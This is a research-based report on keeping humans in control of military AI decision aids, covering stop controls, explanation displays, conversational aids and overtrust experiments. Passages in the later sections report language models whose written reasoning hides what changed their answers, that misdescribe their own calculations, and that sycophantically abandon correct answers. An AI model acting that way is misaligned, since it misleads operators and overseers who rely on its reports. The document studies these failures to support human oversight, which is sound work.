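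The directive's central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the requirement hard to test. An earlier rule required "positive human control" of air defences. In Hawley's experience, that rule changed little, and officials could consider it met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

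On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by early September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI while keeping systems in the field "robust, steerable, controllable". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hurried update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian harm. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves. The update was still pending in late July, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced.

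### Human control in UN discussions

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Puscas found broad agreement by 2022 that people should keep some control over such weapons, but no agreement on what control means. Governments still disagreed about how to define the weapons as of July 2026, according to Just Security.

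The discussions have nevertheless produced a useful list of ways to exercise control. Armies can limit the weapon itself, for example to certain types of target, or limit where and for how long it operates. They can also have a person monitor the weapon during use and intervene if necessary. Puscas considers interfaces especially important to this last form of control, because they let an operator step in when events have made the original plan unsafe.

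A good interface cannot replace other limits on a weapon's use. If an operator has only three seconds to intervene, keeping the weapon out of an area with civilians will protect more people than improving the interface. The operator still needs a good interface, however, because civilians may enter an area that was empty when the commander approved it.

### What a usable stop control requires

The US directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A button on the screen is only part of this. The operator has to notice the problem, decide to stop, send the command and leave enough time for it to take effect:

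notice + decide + send + take effect < time until harm

Suppose a weapon will reach its target in 20 seconds. An operator needs eight seconds to notice a conflict between sources and five to decide. The stop command takes four seconds to arrive and one to take effect. The total is 18 seconds, which leaves two to spare. If the operator also needs permission from a commander who takes ten seconds to answer, the command will take effect too late.

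The chance of preventing a mistake also depends on every step. If operators notice 60 percent of mistakes in time, choose to stop 90 percent of those and have a control that works 95 percent of the time, they will prevent about 51 percent of mistakes (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95). A perfect control would raise this only to 54 percent. If operators noticed 80 percent of mistakes with the original control, they would prevent about 68 percent, so designers may gain more from showing conflicts clearly than from improving the control.

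"Stop" also needs one clear meaning. It could pause the recommendations, prevent new launches or abort a weapon already in flight. An operator who wants to save an aircraft may press a control that blocks new launches and assume that it will also abort the missile in the air. Separate, plainly labelled controls would prevent this, but in an emergency one large control that does everything the system can safely do may be better. If a weapon cannot be aborted after launch, the screen should show this before the operator approves the launch.

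The display should distinguish a command the operator has sent from one the weapon has carried out. "Stop sent" can change to "stopped" once the weapon confirms that it has stopped. If no confirmation comes, the screen should show "stop not confirmed" so that the operator knows to try another channel. A button that only turns grey when pressed could falsely reassure the operator when the network is broken.

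Designers also have to decide what happens when the connection is lost. A weapon that depends on an operator's supervision should not start new engagements when that operator can no longer stop it. But if a system is defending people from incoming missiles, stopping may lead to deaths. Commanders should settle such cases before the system is in use, and the operator's screen should show what the weapon will do without a connection.

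Restarting a system needs as much care as stopping it. The F/A-18 incident began when someone returned a paused system to readiness while a false track was pending. After a stop, the system should discard earlier approvals, show any pending engagements, and require new approval for each one before it can fire again.

On a shared network, the person who first sees a mistake may not control the weapon. Anyone with direct evidence that friendly forces or civilians are in danger should be able to request an immediate hold, and the request should go directly to the person who can stop the weapon. A false request could leave a unit undefended, so the screen should show who sent each request and why.

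Testing a stop control by telling an operator to press it measures only the last two steps. A realistic test would introduce a wrong label without warning during a long, uneventful shift, with friendly forces and civilians present in the simulation. The testers would then measure the time from when the error appeared until the simulated weapon stopped.

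## Explaining the aid's reasoning

Operators can refuse a mistaken recommendation only if they notice the mistake, and an aid that shows its reasoning might help them notice. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what such an aid should show. They use Endsley's three levels of situation awareness but apply them to the aid instead of the operator's surroundings. Level 1 covers what the aid is doing and plans to do, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 its predictions and how uncertain they are.

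Suppose a small ground robot is carrying water to a squad's meeting point and suggests a route.

| Level | What the screen might show | How it could help the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "East track to the meeting point" | The operator knows that the meeting point has moved |
| 2 | "North road is shorter, but its bridge is closed" | The operator has just crossed the bridge and can correct the aid |
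| 3 | "Arrival in 25 to 35 minutes. Ford may be too deep: last checked 6 hours ago" | The operator can send someone to look at the ford |

Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A display limited to those is quicker to read, but in this example it would also hide the mistake about the bridge.

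If an aid is unreliable, seeing more of its reasoning should make people trust it less. A good test of an explanation is therefore whether people accept more of the aid's correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice, but many experiments have measured something else.

### An experiment with three displays

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the model with 45 college students, 15 for each version of a display. The students watched an icon of a ground robot travel across a map with a simulated squad and answered questions about it along the way.

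One group saw only four icons showing the status of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications. A second group also saw coloured zones that showed what caused changes in status, such as rough ground or radio jamming. The third group saw all of this, plus the robot's predicted status at the end of the route and faded zones where the information was uncertain.

| Measure | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
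|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before and after, on one questionnaire | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Students who named the current-status icons as useful | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The extra information did not clearly improve comprehension. A combined test of the four questions found some difference among the groups (p = 0.014), but follow-up tests on each question found none. Students with projections did no better than those with only status and reasons (p = 0.98). The status group did much worse on questions about hazards, but only because its display did not show hazards.

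The results for trust were also weak. On one questionnaire, trust rose only in the group given status and reasons, and the groups' changes in trust differed barely significantly (p = 0.045). No two groups differed significantly, and a second questionnaire did not show the effect. Workload did not differ significantly either.

Boyce and colleagues conclude that such displays can increase understanding, but their results don't support a conclusion that strong. They also say the study is better suited to being a pilot, which seems right with 15 people in each group. Nobody in the third group named the predicted-status icons or the uncertain zones as useful, and most went back to the simple status icons. This may be the most informative result. The students had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether giving reasons helps people catch an aid's mistakes.

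A later version of the robot display did better. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments based on the model, describes a test in which each participant used four versions of the display while also watching for threats. When the display showed projections as well as status and reasons, participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload did not rise. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

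### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed uncrewed vehicles and judged the advice of an aid that proposed a main plan and an alternative for each mission. In three of the eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made the main plan wrong. As the display showed more levels of the model, participants performed better and trusted the aid more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. According to the 2018 review, participants in a replication also performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond.

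The type of mistake may help explain these favourable results. The participants had information that the aid had not used. An explanation is especially useful in that situation because it shows what information the aid used, so the operator can see what is missing.

More recent experiments at the University of Western Australia are less encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. A sparse display showed only how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel and the risk of detection. A fuller display also showed the aid's score for each vehicle and the hazards it had included. The figures below are for students who were not shown the aid's confidence.

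| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Out of 100 recommendations, 75 correct, these students would accept about 64 of the correct ones with the sparse display and 68 with the fuller one. They would accept about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. The fuller display made them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (higher sensitivity, or d'), but also more inclined to agree with the aid. If the aid were recommending engagements, the fuller explanation would have made it more useful but not noticeably safer.

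Telling other students whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help overall. They rejected 74 percent of wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident but only 64 percent when it was highly confident.

The students worked under much easier conditions than combat. The fuller display showed each of the aid's errors as a missing hazard or a wrong number, which students could check against the map. They also learned after every decision whether they had been right. If an explanation does not help people catch more errors under these conditions, designers should not assume that it will in a vehicle under fire.

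Tatasciore and colleagues cite several reviews that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, generally without adding time or workload. But the term "accurate use" can obscure the difference between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In one earlier experiment they describe, more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

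### When the aid's reliability changes

The effect of explanations may depend on how often the aid is right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied both the explanation and the aid's reliability in a similar task with 193 people. The aid was right in either 65 or 90 percent of cases. One display showed its final scores, and the other also showed how it had calculated them.

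With the simpler display, people made worse use of correct advice when the aid was unreliable. The fuller display removed this problem, probably because people could see when a particular recommendation was sound, even though the aid was often wrong. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5.

The fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. People using it rejected 76 percent of the wrong plans from the less reliable aid, but only 65 percent from the more reliable one. The evidence for this drop is weak, since the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong plans out of 120. But it makes sense that people would check an aid less carefully when it is nearly always right. Gegoff and colleagues did not track where people looked, so they could not tell whether people ignored the explanation or misunderstood it.

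Armies should want to field only aids that are rarely wrong, but explanations may be least useful for catching those aids' errors.

In this experiment, higher reliability changed trust but the fuller display did not. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found the same with 61 students who searched pictures of terrain for tanks while using a joystick to keep a moving marker on target. Trust averaged 9.5 out of 12 when the aid was 90 percent reliable and 6.9 when it was 60 percent reliable. Adding one or two reasons to the aid's advice had no significant effect on trust or on how often students handed the task over to it. About a quarter of the students could not later pick out a line of explanation that had never appeared, so many may not have read the explanations closely. Operators who are driving, talking on a radio or watching for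 threats may not read them either.

### Evidence for and against an assessment

After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In the 1990s the programme produced a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer directing the ship's defence. One panel plotted a track's movement over time, including its altitude, so officers did not have to remember a series of numbers. Another listed the evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions needed to maintain it.

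For Iran Air Flight 655, such a panel might have shown this:

| Assessment: Iranian F-14 | |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Took off from a joint civil and military airport; one reply with a military code |
| Evidence against | Climbing steadily; inside a civil airway; sending a civilian code |
| Assumption | The military code came from this aircraft |

The last row, which lists evidence against the label, would have shown the crew which question to ask. Most explanations give only the reasons for a conclusion, which may make an operator more certain of a wrong label. The row also gives a junior crew member something specific to point to when disagreeing with a senior one.

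Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced naval officers and reported the results in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). The teams worked through simulated incidents near a coast, using their usual displays either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early, needed less discussion to clarify the situation, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

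The study's use of experienced officers is a strength, but it tested only eight teams. The teams also used the whole prototype, so the improvement may have come from the plot of each track's movement and not from the list of evidence. The measures above do not show whether officers became less likely to engage a harmless aircraft, the mistake that prompted the research.

Lists of evidence can also mislead by their length. Suppose an object is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. Four weak clues each favour "hostile" by 1.5 to 1, and one strong clue favours "harmless" by 20 to 1. The combined odds are

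1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 20 = 0.25

A list of evidence can show four items for "hostile" and one against even when the probability of "hostile" is only about 20 percent. The display should put the strongest evidence at the top of each list and group clues that come from the same sighting.

### Reasons an operator can check

In Lehman's experiment, one of the reasons for reporting a tank was "Traffic patterns are similar to those identified as hostile movement patterns". The students had no way to check this analytical-sounding explanation because they could not examine traffic in a still picture. A reason such as "long gun barrel, upper left of image, 40 seconds ago" would have shown them where to look and what to look for.

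A useful explanation makes a claim that the operator could find to be false. For example, anyone near the bridge can contradict the claim that it is closed. The operator can't check "Matches known threat behaviour" unless the screen also shows which behaviour and when it happened.

Operators may check an aid's claims about rules against a document instead of an image. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose displays for autonomous ships that show which collision regulation a recommended manoeuvre is based on. A supervisor can then judge whether that regulation applies. A military aid could similarly show which restriction ruled out a route.

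People may not check an aid's answer even when they can. In the toy-block search by Warden and colleagues, people who had a picture of the target to compare with the object still missed more than half of the aid's errors.

Designers can test whether an explanation is informative or merely persuasive by attaching explanations to wrong labels as well as right ones. If people accept more of both than they do without explanations, the explanation has only made the aid more convincing. Asking operators whether they found the explanation helpful would not reveal this.

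### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation can describe the scene accurately and still misdescribe how the software reached its answer. Suppose an aid labels a vehicle "tank" and highlights the gun barrel. The operator sees the barrel and agrees. But the model may have responded mainly to churned mud, because most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in mud. The label is right this time, but the operator has learned the wrong lesson about when to trust the aid, which may also label a tractor in mud "tank".

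Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. This is hard to achieve with machine learning because a model produces a label through a very large number of calculations, few of which correspond to anything a person would call a reason. The explanation is usually a summary of those calculations, or a guess at them, produced in an extra step.

One popular method, LIME, makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and estimates how much each feature contributed. Puscas notes that LIME has sometimes proved unreliable. Methods that highlight parts of an image can also fail. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in image-recognition models with random ones. Some methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture, so their highlights could not have shown what the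 models had learned.

Models that write out their reasoning have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the remaining cases, an operator reading the reasoning would have seen an argument that left out what had changed the answer.

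Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

Neither study involved military software, and both used models that are now old. Newer models may give more faithful explanations, but an army would have to test this for each model it fields. For image recognition, testers can cover the feature cited in the explanation and run the model again. If the label stays "tank" at 94 percent with the barrel hidden, the barrel was probably not the main reason for the label. The test is imperfect, since a real tank has other recognisable features and the covering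 patch may confuse the model. Over many images, though, it should reveal explanations that have little to do with the labels.

Operators can partly protect themselves from misleading explanations by treating an explanation as a pointer to evidence, not as a record of the aid's reasoning. If the explanation cites a barrel and the operator can see it in the image, the barrel supports the label whether or not the model used it. But the operator still learns little about how the aid will perform on the next image.

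### What explanations cost the operator

Puscas argues that dashboards meant to explain an AI system can make it harder to control. Many make sense only to machine-learning experts. They can overwhelm people with detail, reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, or lead operators to accept its output when they should check further. In intense combat, they may add work that operators have no time to do. Even with a simple figure, such as an 87 percent probability that a target is legitimate, an operator still has to decide what to make of the other 13 percent.

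Two experiments on route advice support part of this argument. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people guiding a convoy with an aid that suggested route changes. According to the 2018 review, some participants received only the suggestion, some also received a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and some received both the reason and the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

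In the first experiment, participants had information only about their original route. The short reason made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically, and they chose better routes. Participants who also saw the time performed about as badly as those who received no reason, and both of these groups reported more trust in the aid than the group that saw only the short reason. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to hurt people who were already prone to complacency.

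The wording may partly explain the result, since "1 hour" could mean that the fog is an hour old or an hour away. "Fog reported 1 hour ago" would be clearer. The result shows that a single ambiguous detail can cancel the value of a good explanation, but it is not a reason to hide the age of information.

One reply to Puscas is that an operator does not need the whole explanation at once. Someone who reads four words a second needs ten seconds to read a 40-word explanation, about three times as long as the soldiers in Kogler's live-fire test took to shoot at an enemy. A display could instead show one short line, such as "Against: sending civilian code", and show the rest when the operator taps it. The line should give the strongest evidence against the recommendation, because an operator who sees only supporting evidence has little reason to tap.

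Zhang and colleagues propose that the system estimate the operator's mental state in real time and adjust what it explains and when. This might prevent overload on a ship's remote bridge. With a weapon it carries an extra risk, because the system could remove a warning when the operator is too busy to notice that it has gone. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* considers letting people choose how much is shown instead. Under either approach, the system should always show evidence that could reverse a decision to use force.

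Much of the detail in an explanation belongs in planning and review, when people have time to read it. Puscas accepts that explanations after the event can improve reviews and help people understand how a system behaves. Before an operation, a unit could look through the aid's labels on local images, including its mistakes, and learn, for example, that it tends to confuse farm machinery with armour. Crews would then know which labels to doubt and would need less explanation on the screen.

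Leaving detail for a later review can help prevent future mistakes, though not the one under review, provided that investigators have more than the aid's own explanation. That explanation may not reflect how the aid actually reached its answer, so the system should save the original images, the model version, the label and its confidence, and exactly what the operator saw and for how long.

Such a record would also protect operators. Puscas warns that if an AI system were fully explainable, all the blame for an error might fall on the person who approved its advice. The record should show when the operator did not have a fair chance to catch the mistake, for example because the explanation was on the screen for only two seconds, in small type below three other alerts.

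## How a conversational aid should speak, disagree and present itself

Most on-screen explanations contain only what a designer chose in advance. A conversational aid lets the operator ask for something else, such as why a vehicle has a hostile label, what has changed in the past hour or what would make the label wrong. The answers come from a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies one word, or part of a word, at a time.

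In Dotterway's account, the captain of the USS Vincennes asked about track 4474 after the airliner's track number had changed to 4131. A conversational aid might have helped by pointing out the change. But it would have had to guess which aircraft the captain meant, and it would have worded a wrong guess as fluently as a right one.

A language model can sound certain without good evidence, agree with an operator who is mistaken, or leave out the one report that matters. Such an omission is hard to notice from the summary alone, because a summary that covers only eleven of twelve reports still reads well.

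### Aids that soldiers can talk to

The US Army's replacement for the IVAS headset is moving in this direction. In September 2025, Defense One's *Army picks startup Rivet to build AI-enabled soldier glasses* (2025) described the wider aim as an AI-enabled view of the battlefield and voice command over drone swarms. Anduril unveiled its EagleEye headsets a month later, and the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, claimed they would give soldiers "an AI partner embedded in your display", according to Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025). Army Technology reports that wearers are meant to operate drones, request artillery support and manage robots on the move. By October 2026, Rivet's chief executive envisioned a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands the robots and drones, as Terrill reports. These are makers' claims and plans, and they don't show that soldiers judge better with such an aid.

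Putting an agent between the soldier and the drones creates another point where an order can be misunderstood. Suppose a soldier says "watch the bridge" when there are two bridges. The agent picks one, the drones leave, and the soldier assumes they went to the right place. A short reply such as "two drones to the north bridge, observing only" would take a few seconds and expose the mistake.

The same agent also relays information back to the soldier, who may hear one sentence that summarises several labels, each of which already simplifies an image.

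### A conversation compared with a dashboard

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether conversation helps people catch software errors. The 57 participants reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. Participants judged each alert, used the help their group was given, and then judged it again.

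One group saw only the software's verdict. Another had a dashboard of charts showing which readings had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a language model about the same evidence. The model classified each question, ran the matching analysis, and described the result in ordinary language. A mistake at any of these steps could still produce a convincing answer, such as a correct analysis of a question the person hadn't asked.

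| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgements that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Final judgements that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

When the software contradicted their correct judgements, people abandoned 89 percent of them with the conversation, 71 percent with the dashboard and 43 percent with the verdict alone. Average trust was almost the same for the conversation (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20), so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference between the two. People also rated the conversation's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's.

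Anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70 percent. The conversation group's 71 percent was therefore hardly better than accepting everything.

The figures for agreement and accuracy suggest a smaller difference between the interfaces. Assuming participants could only accept or reject each verdict, both groups with explanations accepted about 13 of the 14 correct verdicts. Of the six wrong verdicts, the dashboard group accepted about 4.2, the same as people who saw only the verdict, and the conversation group accepted about 4.8, or roughly one extra mistake for every two people. The percentages for judgements kept may look more dramatic because each person had at most six relevant cases.

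There are other reasons for caution. Each group had about 19 people, whose results varied widely. The published significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the conversation was worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues call the participants operators, but recruited them for their experience with AI or machine learning. The language model was Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The researchers also deliberately made the software's stated confidence a poor guide to whether it was right.

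Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent written account makes doubt less noticeable, and that people are more likely to inspect raw readings. If so, a conversational aid should show the readings beside its answer so the operator can compare them.

### How wording conveys confidence

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which can serve as a measure of its confidence, but the operator normally sees only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. In the study, 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each was right.

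For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. Readers' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters most for an aid that speaks. At 150 words a minute, GPT-3.5's typical long explanation (115 words) would take 46 seconds, its short one (34 words) about 14, and a bare answer with a statement of confidence (about nine words) under four. Only the last comes close to the time soldiers took to shoot in Kogler's live-fire test, and readers were no worse off without an explanation.

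The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging the answers' accuracy, but this does not show that the method works in live use.

Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better, and chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Admitting uncertainty therefore helps most when the operator has another source to check. For example, "Not sure. Drone 2 has a better angle" is more useful than "Not sure" alone.

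Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested hedged answers with 404 people who used a simulated AI search engine for medical questions. First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so designers who make an aid sound less like a person may lose some of the benefit of hedging.

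The aid also needs a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. US intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. An aid could use a similar scale if testers check how often its "likely" answers are right. The qualifier should come first, because an operator may act before hearing the end of the sentence.

### Answers that agree too readily

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training on people's ratings of model answers, since people often prefer answers that match their own views.

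*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested how models responded when told that a correct answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested how three later models responded to objections on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58 percent of cases. They corrected a wrong answer in 44 percent of all cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15 percent.

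All of these models are now old, so an army would have to measure the habit in whichever model it fields. The split in the later results also shows why a simple rule against changing an answer would be a mistake. The aid should change its answer when an operator supplies evidence, such as "I can see a red cross on the side", but not when the operator only asks "Are you sure?"

A sycophantic aid can make one soldier's guess look like two sources to others on the network. For example, a soldier who suspects that a distant vehicle is a tank asks, "That's a tank, isn't it?" The aid agrees, and the soldier reports a tank "confirmed by AI". Everyone who reads that report will think the aid identified the vehicle independently.

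Testers can check whether the operator's wording sways the aid by asking about the same image in three ways: "What is it?", "It's a tank, isn't it?" and "It's a tractor, isn't it?" The aid should identify the object the same way each time. The network could also record whether the operator suggested an identity before the aid gave one, so that others can judge how much weight to give their agreement.

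### When a machine disagrees at random

An aid that disagrees can be just as persuasive, even if it has no basis for disagreeing. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight grey images one after another, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had.

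After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The instructions reminded them that an error could kill children. They got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
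|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification after disagreement | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after disagreement | 54% | 41% |
| Changed the decision about force after disagreement | 62% | 67% |

The robot disagreed half the time, so overall accuracy fell to about 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second, where the online participants ended up little better than chance.

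It is harder to estimate how many correct judgements people gave up. If their initial judgements were equally accurate whether they then met agreement or disagreement, the first experiment's averages imply that disagreement led them to abandon about 53 percent of their correct judgements and 72 percent of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 70 and 62 percent. These rates are only rough, because the second result conflicts with the published finding that people in both experiments were more willing to abandon wrong judgements than correct ones.

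Changing one's mind was not foolish in itself. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, an operator who is right 72 percent of the time should usually defer to an aid that is right 90 percent of the time. When they disagree, the odds that the aid is right are

(0.28 × 0.90) / (0.72 × 0.10) = 3.5 to 1

If the aid is guessing, the odds are 0.28 to 0.72, and the operator should ignore it. The participants got no feedback that would let them learn which kind of adviser they had.

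The number of disagreements could have given them a clue. An operator who is right 72 percent of the time would disagree with the better aid in about 32 percent of cases, and with one that was guessing in half of them. Over 12 trials, that means about four disagreements instead of six, a difference too small to notice. But a unit that used an aid for weeks could count the disagreements and ask for a check when their share rose. It could not tell from the count alone whether the aid or the operators had got worse.

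The robot's random agreement also made people who kept their answer about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although it gave them no new information. A sycophantic aid would raise its operators' confidence in this way every time.

Two results are more reassuring. People who kept their judgement when the robot disagreed had started out more confident than those who changed it (66 points against 49 in the first experiment), so a strong memory made people somewhat harder to sway. People were also less likely to change a judgement from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

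The second experiment replicated the main result in a larger and more varied group, although the same researchers ran it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment resembled military practice. Participants had to recall a symbol from a rapid series of images, while an operator can often look at the object again.

By contrast, participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, often questioned whether a robot could understand morality. None of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly, and one called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Both findings may be right, since people may resist a machine's moral advice and still defer to it about what is in a picture. They may also defer more than they realise, because written comments record what people think they did, while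 Holbrook and colleagues counted changed decisions.

### What human-like presentation adds

Holbrook and colleagues also varied how human the robot seemed. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. The second experiment compared three virtual robots.

| Robot | Changed their identification after disagreement |
|---|---|
| Machine that explained the task, then gave its advice in a text box | 65.1% |
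| Machine that spoke and responded to each choice | 68.9% |
| Human-shaped robot with the same speech, plus gestures and facial expressions | 67.9% |

When the aid disagreed with people, responsive speech seems to have made them change their judgement three or four percentage points more often, or 30 or 40 more times per 1,000 disagreements. Giving the aid a human shape seems to have added nothing further. The effect on decisions to use force was less clear.

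Perceived ability had a more consistent effect. People who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to change their answer. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9, although only the robot was guessing.

The experiments give designers a reason to leave out a face or an emotional voice, which have no evident benefit on a task like this. But a plain text box is only a small protection, because an operator will still defer to an impersonal aid that seems to know more. Showing operators how often the aid has been wrong on similar images may help more than making it sound like a machine.

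### Behaviours to test

An army could turn these findings into requirements for a conversational aid and test each one before soldiers use it.

| Required behaviour | How to test it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate observation from inference | Ask what the sensors detected after removing part of an image | The answer describes the missing part as observed |
| Say "I do not know" | Ask about objects that no sensor has covered | The answer supplies a likely identity |
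| Raise contrary evidence unasked | Hide one contrary report among eleven that agree | The summary omits it |
| Disagree without pressing | Have the operator keep a different view | The aid repeats its case without new evidence |
| Accept refusal | Have the operator reject a suggestion | The suggestion returns in other words |
| Never urge an attack | Ask "Should I fire?" in many ways | The answer encourages the use of force |

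A conversational aid can separate observation from inference simply by saying "Seen: man carrying a long tube. Inferred: weapon." The operator then knows which part to check. "An armed man is approaching" merges the two, and anyone who repeats it will pass on the inference as a sighting.

An aid that says "I do not know" when it is unsure will withhold some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose an aid answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, and half of those answers would have been correct, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 88 percent. The operator avoids ten wrong answers but loses ten right ones. This is worthwhile if there is time to look again, but not if the operator will guess instead.

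Contrary evidence is too important to leave to a language model's summary, which may omit it. The system can copy disagreements between sources, nearby friendly positions and any evidence of civilians directly from its records into a fixed place beside the answer. Testers should still vary where the contrary report appears among the twelve reports, because a model may handle the first better than the seventh.

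A conversational aid must be able to disagree with an operator to help catch the operator's mistakes. It should state a disagreement once, with evidence the operator can check, such as "This target is labeled a tank, but the 11:02 image shows farm machinery." It should not raise the disagreement again unless the evidence changes.

A current warning that friends or civilians are close can stay on the screen after the operator has read it, but a suggestion to attack should disappear once the operator has refused it. Repeating the warning may delay an attack, while repeating the suggestion may cause a death, which cannot be undone. Delay can also lead to deaths, so the warning should show how old its evidence is.

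An aid that never urges an attack can still help a soldier in danger. It can report an immediate threat, such as "person behind you, ten metres", without telling the soldier what to do about it. If a soldier asks whether to fire, the aid can give the evidence on each side and say what is still unknown. The rule against urging an attack also has to cover indirect pressure. "You are running out of time" presses the soldier to act without saying so, and "clear to engage" suggests an authority that the aid does not have.

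These tests need to include people as well as software, because a model can pass every one in a laboratory and still lead a tired operator to stop looking at the image.
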